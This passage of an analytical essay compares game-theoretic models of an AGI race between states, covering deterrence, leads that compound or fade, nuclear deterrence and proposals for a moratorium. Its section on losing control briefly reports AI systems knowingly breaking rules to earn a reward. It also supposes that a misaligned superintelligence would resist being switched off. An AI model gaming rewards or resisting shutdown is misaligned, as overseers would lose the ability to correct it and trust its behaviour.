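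The last column of the table covers the case where the rival can retaliate. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both states start out cautious, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. A state that cheats gives up the better interim returns in every later round and also bears the shared loss whenever AGI arrives. With these numbers, the threat of retaliation keeps both states cautious until the chance of arrival reaches about 68 percent, compared with 25 percent when the rival never reacts.

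But a grim trigger punishes a state only in the rounds after it cheats. If AGI arrives in the same round as the cheating, no later rounds remain, and the state that gained most from cheating escapes punishment. As arrival becomes certain, only the one-shot payoffs matter, 6 for caution and 6.6 for acceleration, so no threat of later punishment can deter cheating. The threat also depends on noticing the cheating in time.

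Abraham and colleagues hold p fixed, though they acknowledge that it may change as the technology advances. If the chance of arrival rises steadily and both states can see it rising, the threat fails much earlier. Once AGI is almost certain to arrive in the next round, both will race whatever has happened before, so a state that cheats in the round before that has no future cooperation to lose. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, and in the example the agreement fails in every round back to the one where the chance first passed 25 percent. Real governments can't see the date that clearly, which probably makes an agreement easier to sustain.

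### When second place is better

All of this assumes that A is larger than B, but it may not be, since a country that follows can copy what worked and avoid what failed. Abraham and colleagues mention this second-mover advantage only as a limitation, but it would change the structure of the game.

Swap the two payoffs in the example, so that A is 2 and B is 10, and keep c at 1. Accelerating now buys a better chance of the worse outcome. Against a cautious rival, a state gets 6 by cooperating and 3.4 by accelerating. Against a hurried rival it gets 6.6 by cooperating and 5 by accelerating. Cooperating is dominant, so this is Harmony. (The RAND appendix says that mutual caution can be the only equilibrium only if caution makes a state *more* likely to be first. The study's own payoff table doesn't require that.)

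China might see things this way. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), suggests that Beijing could be content to let the Americans win the race to AGI and concentrate on espionage, expecting to put the technology to better use. If only one state thinks this way and its rival knows it, the rival can count on its restraint. Whether the rival also holds back depends on c. In the example, it cooperates when c is 3 but races alone when c is 1. A Chinese preference for second place would therefore end the two-sided race but might not slow the United States.

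### Whether a small lead grows or fades

Many people who write about AGI assume instead that the loser gets almost nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two players deciding when to deploy AGI, gives the follower a share of the market but treats that share as likely to be close to zero. In the running example, the loser gets 2 out of a total of 12. If the loser got nothing and the winner got all 12, the dividing line would rise from 1.6 to 2.4. If the loser got two-fifths of the total, the line would fall to about 0.5. So it matters a great deal whether a country that builds AGI a few months early will stay ahead.

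In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, another RAND study, Sytsma (2026) models an economic leader and a follower. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts from 3 to 24 months. After that, Sytsma tracks the gaps between the two in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and the hardware they have to run it. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if these gaps reinforce one another, so that its lead keeps growing and the follower can't realistically restore the balance.

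The feedback works as follows. Better AI spreads further through the economy, and wider use produces experience that makes the AI better. Meanwhile the follower copies the leader's technology, and the leader begins to run out of new uses for its own. When hardware is plentiful and a lead in quality tends to shrink if left alone, the gap grows if

βρ > λ₁λ₂.

Here β is how strongly use improves quality, and ρ is how strongly quality expands use. The two λs are the yearly rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close by themselves. Sytsma describes two scenarios that begin with the same six-month head start. In the "scaling wall", both λs are 0.25 and the feedback is weak, with β at 0.05 and ρ at 0.1. The product of β and ρ is 0.005, less than the λs' product of 0.0625, so the lead fades. In the "development flywheel", both λs are 0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. Their product is 0.81,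 more than the λs' product of 0.04, so the lead compounds.

Shortages of chips and data centers slow a leader down, but they can also protect it. If the leader spends its extra income on hardware, the follower faces the same shortage with less money. A lead can also compound more directly if better AI speeds up AI research, a process writers on AI call an intelligence explosion.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time with parameters picked at random from wide ranges. The leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. The lead faded in 20 to 24 percent of runs, whether the head start lasted 3 months or 24 months.

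These shares are not forecasts, and Sytsma doesn't present them that way. An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. The parameter that controls it ranged from −0.30 to 0.50, and any positive value means that a lead in quality produces a further lead. More than 60 percent of all runs therefore assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. The model also assumes that AGI works as intended and that other countries don't form alliances against the leader.

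The more useful finding is that the length of a head start matters less than whether the lead then compounds. A government that counts the months between American and Chinese models learns little about A − B unless it also knows whether the lead will compound. With that knowledge, it could also judge whether it can safely wait. Sytsma tested how a follower could still respond once the leader was five times as rich, for example by restricting the leader's access to computing hardware and its supply chains. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of cases with one. A government that expected leads to come from sales and investment could reasonably plan to hold back and respond later, like the opponents of a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. The same plan would be much riskier if the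 government expected AI to improve itself.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a state could get far enough ahead in AI to dominate the others. They imagine AI capabilities as a series of levels, where a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but might not dominate one at level 29. Catching up may be easier than pushing the frontier forward, particularly if a rival can train its own model on the leading model's answers. Rivals could also keep the gap small through sabotage or by stealing the leading model. Observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where the top level means being able to stop a well-resourced state that makes the theft a priority.

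The obvious objection is that an intelligence explosion could give the leading state a large advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would have the advantage. This reply seems weaker than the rest of their case. It depends on governments fearing a harm that all states would share, and a government that trusts its own engineers to keep control would still see a large gain in being first. They say that none of their considerations is conclusive, and they reduce the payoff for racing alone only modestly, though in their table that reduction is enough by itself to stop racing from being the dominant strategy.

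### What a lead could do to a nuclear power

A large economic lead is most frightening if the leading country can turn it into military control. The political scientist James Fearon argues, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that even massive growth from AGI would not let a country conquer a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, and there is no reliable defense against them. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, a country like that without a strong ally would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power.

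To change this, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroys all the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles and destroy them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The target could also add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A perfect missile shield would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it into the country in advance. Russia has already responded to American missile defense by developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that the shield couldn't stop.

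Fearon allows for some military gains from being first. AGI might help the first country to use it on the battlefield seize territory that matters less to its rival, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he compares nuclear powers contesting vital interests to bidders at an auction. The outcome depends on which side will run the greater risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side may accept more risk because it cares more. He therefore sees less reason to take costly or dangerous measures out of fear that China will get AGI first.

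In the RAND model's terms, Fearon is saying that B is higher than many people think. If protection from conquest raised B from 2 to 7 in the running example, the dividing line would fall from 1.6 to 0.6. It would stay above zero because the winner might still gain markets and influence that the loser wants. The United States and China both have this protection, but countries without nuclear weapons don't.

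Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think being first is worth less than is often claimed, but they are less confident about the nuclear balance. They worry that AI could make it easier to locate warheads and submarines, and that autonomous weapons could knock out command systems before anyone could respond. Fearon answers that the threatened state would take countermeasures, and the history he cites supports him. But countermeasures take time, and he concedes that the arms racing they set off could itself be dangerous. He also thinks that each side's fear that the other will strike first is most dangerous during a crisis.

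### The advantage that leaders believe in

Even if Fearon is right, leaders may not agree with him. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what decision-makers believe AGI will do, and when they expect it, than on what it will really do. He is writing about attacks on a rival's AI program, but the same is true of racing, because A and B are a government's own estimates.

Suppose that second place is worth 8, but both governments believe it is worth 2. The true dividing line is then 0.4, so with c at 1 the game is a Stag Hunt, and good evidence of each other's restraint would be enough. The governments think the line is 1.6, which would make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. They both accelerate, and each gets an expected 8 when mutual restraint would have given it 9. They may never discover their mistake, because each can attribute its rival's acceleration to the size of the prize.

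Mueller advises a country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival is already insecure. He doubts that the American government could do much about such overselling even if it tried, because companies and individuals seeking investment have a louder voice and good reasons to promise more.

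## How bad an accident is thought to be

A government that overestimates what it would gain by winning an AI race may still hold back if it fears an accident enough. In an ordinary arms race, each state pays for its own weapons and suffers from its rival's, but a state that loses control of a superintelligence suffers along with its rival and everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that arms races have always carried the risks of being overtaken and of provoking a war, and that only the risk of losing control is new.

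Losing control means an AI system pursues a goal its makers didn't intend and they can't stop it. This can happen even if the system isn't hostile or conscious. Developers train AI partly by rewarding behavior that looks right, which leaves them unsure why a system behaves as it does. Rendall and colleagues cite systems that have already knowingly broken rules to earn a reward. A superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal would probably resist being switched off, since being off would prevent it from reaching almost any goal.

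### Which harms both sides would share

Misuse differs from an accident because the AI does what its owner wants. If the United States used an obedient superintelligence to dominate China, only China would lose, and fear of this gives China a reason to build faster.

A war over AI would hurt both sides, but somebody has to start it, so deterrence might prevent it. It could also break out over an AI that would have turned out harmless, if one side believed the other was about to gain a decisive advantage.

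Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add two slower dangers. Rapid advances could disrupt one part of society after another until the whole collapses, or competition could push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems that each behave as intended. States would share these harms too, but no single launch would cause them, so they fit poorly into models with one probability of catastrophe. The dangers rest on different assumptions, so a government that finds rogue AI far-fetched still has reason to worry about the others.

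### When building alone stops paying

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by philosophy PhD student Vaughn Papenhausen, works out how likely a catastrophe must be to deter a state. It answers people who think no treaty could hold, including Hunter Ash, who had argued that states can't deter each other from building superintelligence unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

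In the essay's model, two states each choose whether to build a superintelligence. Only the first superintelligence matters, because it can defeat or prevent any later one. If both states build, each has an even chance of being first. With probability p, the first builder loses control of its AI and both states get −D. If it keeps control, it gets W and its rival gets −L. If neither state builds, nothing changes and each gets 0.

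| Outcome | Payoff to a state |
|---|---|
| Both hold back (CC) | 0 |
| It builds alone (DC) | (1 − p)W − pD |
| It holds back alone (CD) | −(1 − p)L − pD |
| Both build (DD) | (1 − p)(W − L)/2 − pD |

A state that expects its rival to hold back can get 0 by doing the same. Building alone is worse than that once pD is larger than (1 − p)W, which happens when

p > W/(W + D).

| How bad catastrophe is | Building alone stops paying when p is above |
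|---|---|
| As bad as winning is good (D = W) | 50% |
| 9 times as bad (D = 9W) | 10% |
| 99 times as bad (D = 99W) | 1% |

Ash's figure is therefore about right only for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be no worse than winning would be good. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of over 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. A government that also saw at least a 10 percent chance, and thought disaster would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good, would not want to build alone.

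L does not appear in the threshold because a state can't lose the race to a rival that isn't building. It appears only in the two outcomes where the rival builds. If the rival builds, building beats holding back by (1 − p)(W + L)/2, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. The term pD cancels, as the shared harm does in the RAND model. So a state builds if it expects its rival to, and the game is a Stag Hunt above the threshold. Below the threshold, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if L equals W, as Papenhausen assumes. If L were zero and D were 9W, the game would be a Deadlock when p was below about 5 percent.

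The threshold also depends on what a state expects from a mutual pause. If the state values the pause at s instead of 0, the threshold becomes (W − s)/(W + D). When D is 9W, the threshold falls from 10 to 5 percent for a state that expects the pause to lead to safe AI later and values the pause at half of W. It rises to 15 percent for a state that expects its rival to break out of the pause eventually and values the pause at minus half of W. Fear of losing can therefore raise the threshold if the state doubts that the pause will last.

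Some leaders may value winning as highly as they fear catastrophe. A reader commented under the essay that getting superintelligence soon could let someone in power live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Papenhausen replied that government decision-makers mostly aren't thinking about life extension, though company heads might be. The reader answered that government decision-makers will start thinking about it at about the same time they take extinction seriously, since both ideas follow from taking superintelligence seriously. This is a good objection because the threshold depends only on the ratio of D to W. If a government comes to believe in much more powerful AI and both numbers rise tenfold, the threshold doesn't change.

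### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, don't estimate p at all. They begin with what people who want to race already believe and argue that, on those beliefs, racing is a mistake. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, large enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent.
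2. States are rational, put their survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.
3. A state that saw its rival about to gain such an advantage might attack to prevent it.
4. A system that could defeat any army could defeat its builder's too, and it would probably have improved too fast for anyone to learn to control it.
5. Even if the builder kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions.
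6. Each state would therefore prefer that neither built, and would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. The game is a trust dilemma, or Stag Hunt.

(The payoff table in the paper doesn't match this conclusion. It gives a state more for holding back alone than for joining a race, which makes cooperating dominant. Two cells appear to be swapped.)

Katzke and Futerman don't defend the first two premises, because they are addressing people who already hold them. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, premise 1 is false, and they would say that this also removes the reason to race. But a state might race for faster growth or better conventional weapons without expecting to conquer anyone. In the RAND model, any advantage to being first can be enough to make a state race if the shared harm is small. Katzke and Futerman's argument gives such a state little reason not to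 race, because an AI that couldn't defeat a rival's army might not be able to defeat its builder's either.

Premise 2 requires governments to understand how powerful AI could be, but they could understand that and still trust their engineers to control it. They could also dismiss the whole subject as science fiction, which Rendall and colleagues think likely. Dismissing it would make them less likely to attack a rival's project, but also less worried about their own. Fearon, for example, asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that we can't currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

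Leaders who accept the danger may still think it too distant to matter much. Suppose D is 9W and the catastrophe would come ten years after the benefits of winning. A government that discounts the future by 10 percent a year treats that loss as about 3.5W, and its threshold for building alone rises from 10 to about 22 percent. A president facing an election within four years may discount the future even more steeply.

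The danger of war in premise 3 applies even to a state that builds alone. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid it. The rival might not realize what superintelligence means, which contradicts premise 2. The builder might keep its project secret, which would be hard given the data centers and energy involved. Or the rival might think it could win the race, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can't steal the work has more reason to attack the project.

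Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. They add that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that either country might take such a risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Even a modest chance of war could change a state's decision. If W is 1, D is 9 and p is 5 percent, building alone is worth 0.5. A 10 percent chance that the rival attacks first, causing a loss of 5, would lower that value to −0.05.

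Premise 4 is convincing about how bad a loss of control would be, since the builder of a system that could defeat every army on earth would have no defense against it. It is less convincing about how likely a loss of control is. Katzke and Futerman reason that only a sudden leap could bring a decisive advantage, because rivals would copy or attack a project that improved slowly, and that control is hardest during such a leap. But in Sytsma's simulations, leads sometimes grew over years without AI improving itself. Katzke and Futerman allow for a slow route in a footnote but consider it less likely.

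Premise 5 describes a harm to citizens, which a president or party leader who expected to be in control might not see as a harm to themselves. Katzke and Futerman are mainly concerned with American democracy. That concern doesn't apply to China's leaders, who don't govern a liberal democracy, but they might well fear a coup by whoever ran the project.

The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. In a Stag Hunt, building *alone* must be worse than mutual restraint, but some of the dangers, such as cutting corners to stay ahead, arise mostly when both sides race. Those dangers may not be enough to end a Prisoner's Dilemma. Katzke and Futerman say that a "non-negligible" probability of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough to make both states prefer restraint, but by Papenhausen's formula it may not be. A 5 percent chance of catastrophe is not negligible, yet if D is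 9W and there is no other danger, a state still does better by building alone than under mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman's argument gives anyone who expects a decisive advantage a reason to think D is very large, but that person can still think p is very small.

One of their own examples shows how little mistrust it takes to start a race. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. So it builds, accepting the smaller risk to humanity to avoid the larger risk to itself.

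### What a second racer adds to the danger

If a state expects its rival to build anyway, its best choice depends on whether its own project would add to the danger. Modelers make different assumptions about this.

| What determines the danger | Best reply to a rival that races |
|---|---|
| One racer already imposes the whole harm | Race, however bad the harm |
| Each project adds its own danger | Hold back if the added danger outweighs the cost of being second |
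| The winner's care | Hold back if catastrophe is bad enough |
| The more capable of the two projects | The leader may slow down, but the laggard races |

Papenhausen, the RAND study and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* all make the assumption in the top row, and the last draws the bleakest conclusion from it. In its model, a state can deploy AGI first at a cost of I, or let its rival deploy. The AI is safe with probability π and is then worth V to the leader. If it isn't safe, both states lose D. When the follower gets nothing from safe AI, the leader's payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. The expected harm is the same in both payoffs, so a state prefers to go first whenever πV is larger than I.

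Suppose π is 0.8, V is 2, I is 1 and D is 10. Going first is worth −1.4 and going second −2, so the state deploys its AI even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed. If D is 100, the payoffs are −19.4 and −20, and the gap is still 0.6. *Strategic Preemption* calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region", which widens as D grows.

However, this model assumes that the rival will deploy, so it never compares going first with an outcome in which nobody deploys. In Papenhausen's table, the harm cancels in the same way once the rival is building. So the result doesn't rule out a Stag Hunt, since it describes that game's bad equilibrium. The paper's claim that smaller disasters won't deter the racers is therefore too strong, because such a disaster might persuade each state that the other will stop.

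Fear of catastrophe can even speed up a race if each state thinks its own program is safe and only its rival's is dangerous. Suppose, in the same example, that the rival's AI is safe with probability 0.75 instead of 0.8. The advantage of going first rises from 0.6 to 1.1 when D is 10, and to 5.6 when D is 100. *Strategic Preemption* calls the extra amount a "saviour premium". A state that trusts its own program is also more willing to build when its rival is holding back, because p in Papenhausen's threshold is the risk from the state's own program. Suppose that two states each put their own risk at 5 percent and the other's at 20 percent, and D is 9W. Each would build even if it were sure that the other would not. If they averaged their estimates, both would put the risk from either program at 12.5 percent, and neither would want to build alone.

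Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this case for the United States in 2024, arguing that a healthy American lead would leave time to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan works only if China doesn't attack first and Washington spends its lead on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would use it that way.

Racing is less attractive if each project can cause a catastrophe by itself. Aldana's formulas give each program its own danger, and Papenhausen agreed in the comments that cooperation could then become dominant. Suppose each project escapes control with probability p, independently of the other, and either failure ruins both states. With L equal to W, once p is above W/D, holding back is better even against a rival that builds. If D is 9W, that threshold is about 11 percent, while building alone stops being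 worthwhile at 10 percent. The game is therefore a Stag Hunt only between 10 and about 11 percent, and above that range it is Harmony.

This second threshold does depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the threshold rises from 11 to 25 percent. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials with the Cold War attitude of "Better dead than Red" might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. The assumption that the projects' risks are independent also overstates the case for restraint. Two projects that use similar methods would probably fail in similar ways, so the second would add less danger than the first.

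A second racer can also make the first more careless. If D = 9W, L = W and a lone builder has a 10 percent chance of losing control, a state does better to hold back while its rival builds if a two-sided race would raise that chance above 20 percent. In Roussel and colleagues' model, restraint can also benefit a state because the winner's care determines the risk, and a cautious state that still wins causes no catastrophe.

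In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI developers that can change speed at any time. The developers are companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the top speed of AI development. Whenever the more capable developer's AI is ahead of safety research, both developers risk a disaster that would end their profits. A developer's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β.

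The result depends on the hazard, which is roughly the rate at which disaster would strike during a race. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the two developers can't sustain a safe pace. Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and a safe pace are equilibria, as in a Stag Hunt. At higher hazards, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a developer with a lead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. It gives up part of its lead for a period without danger. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then races again gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing throughout.

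Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, to 0.1 and 0.2 if g rises to 0.9. Impatient developers are generally more inclined to race, because they give less weight to the greater danger that builds up later in a race. If safety research is already far behind, the leader keeps racing regardless of what its rival does, because it would lose too much growth during a long pause while existing systems remained dangerous. Because the leader's AI determines the risk, a developer that is behind can't reduce the danger by slowing down, so only the leader has this reason to hold back alone.

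## Who is ahead, and how sure they are of it

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader has a reason to slow down alone. To do so, a government has to know that it is ahead and how much it can slow down before its rival overtakes it. Rivals guard that information closely, and governments have guessed wrong before. The capability gap affects who is likely to win, and each state's beliefs about the gap affect how that state acts.

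### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of this problem that several later models extend. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

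A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the winner's advantage, called the "enmity" between the teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The importance of capability depends on µ. When µ is small, the teams are nearly equal and a slight cut in safety can decide the race. When µ is large, one team is usually so far ahead that reducing safety rarely changes the winner. As expected, the risk of disaster falls as µ rises and as enmity falls, but the effect of knowledge is surprising. The table applies the formulas to two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2.

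| What each team knows | Safety of the winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 1 | 0% |
| Only its own capability, x | x/2 | 33% |
| Both capabilities | The gap between the teams, up to 1 | 42% |

If a team that knows nothing about who is ahead cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by five percentage points, which adds 0.05 to its expected payoff. The cut also adds a 10 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers the expected payoff by 0.05. The team gains nothing overall, so it stays safe.

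When two teams each know only their own strength, a weak team cuts corners on safety because it has little chance of winning otherwise, while a strong team can be careful and still have a good chance. The stronger team wins, so the danger is high only if both teams are weak.

When both teams' capabilities are public, the laggard can win only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than the gap in capability. A leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore sets its safety at 0.3, because the laggard would need a level below zero to overtake it. If the leader set its safety any higher, the laggard would be tempted to undercut it. The leader wins, but with a 70 percent chance of disaster. Close races are dangerous because a smaller lead results in less safety, and teams know when they are in a close race because capabilities are public.

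This ranking doesn't always hold. If e and µ are both 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when teams know only their own capability and 67 percent when they know both. Ignorance is still safest, at 50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this sort of ignorance, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

Every team in the model has to build AI, so the model cannot show when states would agree to stop. It does suggest how bad mutual defection would be, which affects how much an agreement is worth.

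### When knowing the rival's progress helps

The more capable team in this model always wins if both are equally careful. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it with a number m for how "decisive" the race is. The chance that state i beats state j is

1 / (1 + e^(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ))),

where k is a state's capability minus its safety and e is now the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718. A state with a lead of 0.1 in k wins 55 percent of the time when m is 2 and 88 percent of the time when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

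More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether states should want to know each other's capabilities. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of both capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer when it is below.

When the gap between states is made public, they compete less if it is large and take more risks if it is small. Once luck matters enough to the outcome, however, close rivals gain little from recklessness and quickly become more careful. States that know only their own strength become careful more slowly, and the weak ones keep taking risks against rivals they may have no hope of catching.

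Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases:

| | Small gap with a capable leader | Large gap with a capable leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities private** | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear program | High risk: the race for intercontinental missiles |
| **Capabilities public** | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The race to build intercontinental missiles is the most instructive case for AI. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 of these missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

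The cases illustrate the model but don't test it very well. The main danger of the missile race was war, while the disaster in the model is an accident with the technology itself. South Africa also wasn't a near-equal of the superpowers in any ordinary sense. In the missile race, Americans believed they were far behind when they were in fact ahead, so the table makes sense only if "gap" means the gap a state believes exists.

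The atomic bomb is a better example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of what was needed. The work became secret, the United States spent heavily on it, and scientists went ahead with the first test although some still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

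Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosing capabilities helps early in a race, while secrecy may be safer near the end. They also warn that hype about language models could make states reckless, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. That estimate is now out of date, and AI development looks more like the later stage they describe. If so, proof that two countries are nearly level could make them less careful unless it comes with an agreement.

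### A moratorium between unequal states

Roussel and colleagues use the same kind of contest but give states a choice between racing and pausing. They also let a catastrophe be much worse than losing to a rival, which Armstrong and colleagues had left out. Their model has five inputs:

- Δ is the capability gap, which is 0 when the two states are equal.
- W is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
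- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the value of a safe win. If C is 2, the catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the more luck affects who wins.
- s is safety. A state that pauses has s = 1 and runs no risk. A state that races has s = 0.85, a 15 percent risk of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of experts.

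If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival gets a boost equal to a capability lead of 1 − s, or 0.15. With B = (1 − s)/σ, a state does better to pause if C is above the threshold in this table:

| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1 | sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1 |
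| **Laggard** | W(1 − e^(−B))P/(1 − s) − 1 | sW(e^B − 1)P/(1 − s) − 1 |

If two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.2 both pause, each wins safely half the time and gets 0.5 on average. If one races instead, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 68 percent, but each win is worth only 0.85 − 0.15C on average. Its expected payoff from racing, 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15C), is below 0.5 when C is above about 0.76, so above that value a state pauses if its rival does.

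If the rival is racing, a state that pauses wins only 32 percent of the time and also faces the rival's 15 percent risk whenever the rival wins, so pausing is worth it only when C is above about 2.16. At parity, therefore, both states race when C is below 0.76, and each pauses whatever the other does when C is above 2.16. In between, the game is a Stag Hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the "Trust" world.

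A gap creates a fourth outcome. With Δ = 0.2 the leader wins 73 percent of the time when both make the same choice. These are the payoffs when C is 1, with the leader's first:

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.50, 0.31 |
| **Leader races** | 0.60, 0.02 | 0.47, 0.08 |

The leader does better to pause whatever the laggard does. It is likely to win anyway, so racing adds little to its chances and risks a victory it already expects. The laggard does better to race whatever the leader does, because its caution would mostly protect a prize that the leader will win. So the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The laggard then wins 44 percent of the time, and the overall risk of catastrophe is about 7 percent, compared with 15 percent if both raced. A treaty for both to pause would fail here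 even with perfect trust and perfect inspection, because the laggard's payoff is 0.31 if it races while the leader pauses and only 0.27 if both pause.

The thresholds change a lot with σ:

| Value of C above which a state pauses | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Equal states, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Leader, gap 0.2, σ = 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| Laggard, gap 0.2, σ = 0.2 | 1.57 | 3.63 |

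When σ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, a state that races against a paused rival wins 82 percent of the time instead of 68, so it must fear catastrophe more before it will give up racing. The second threshold rises even more, because a state that pauses alone now wins only 18 percent of the time. The Stag Hunt takes up most of the added range and now runs from 1.59 to 8.86.

A smaller winner's advantage has the opposite effect. For equal states with σ at 0.2, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.23 and 1.22. Evidence that the loser of the race would still do reasonably well, such as Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence, could therefore help bring about a pause as much as greater fear of AI would.

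### What a "pause" means in the formulas

Two equal states that both pause still get 0.5 each because one of them goes on to build superintelligence and wins. The payoffs for pausing are those of slow, perfectly safe development, although Roussel and colleagues describe pausing as a temporary halt and call it a moratorium in their title. These payoffs make the model more favorable to restraint than a model of a real halt would be.

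The formulas can be adapted to a case where a state that halts builds nothing, so a rival that races alone is sure to win. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C. If both states value the present at 0.5, midway between winning and losing, racing alone is worse than the present only when C is above 2.33. If they value the present no more highly than losing, C must be above 5.67. Both thresholds are far above the original 0.76.

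Halting alone also no longer makes sense in this model because, as in Papenhausen's essay, a state whose rival is racing always does better to race too. This rules out the outcome in which the leader pauses while the laggard races, and the one in which both would pause whatever the other did. Only a race or a Stag Hunt remains. A leader may well still have reason to slow down alone.

Another problem is that Roussel and colleagues present σ partly as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always succeeds. To represent doubt about feasibility, the model would need an extra outcome in which nobody wins. Mathematically, σ is 1/m, where m is decisiveness in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. The σ values of 0.2 and 0.1 correspond to m values of 5 and 10, which are on either side of the point where public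 knowledge became dangerous in their example.

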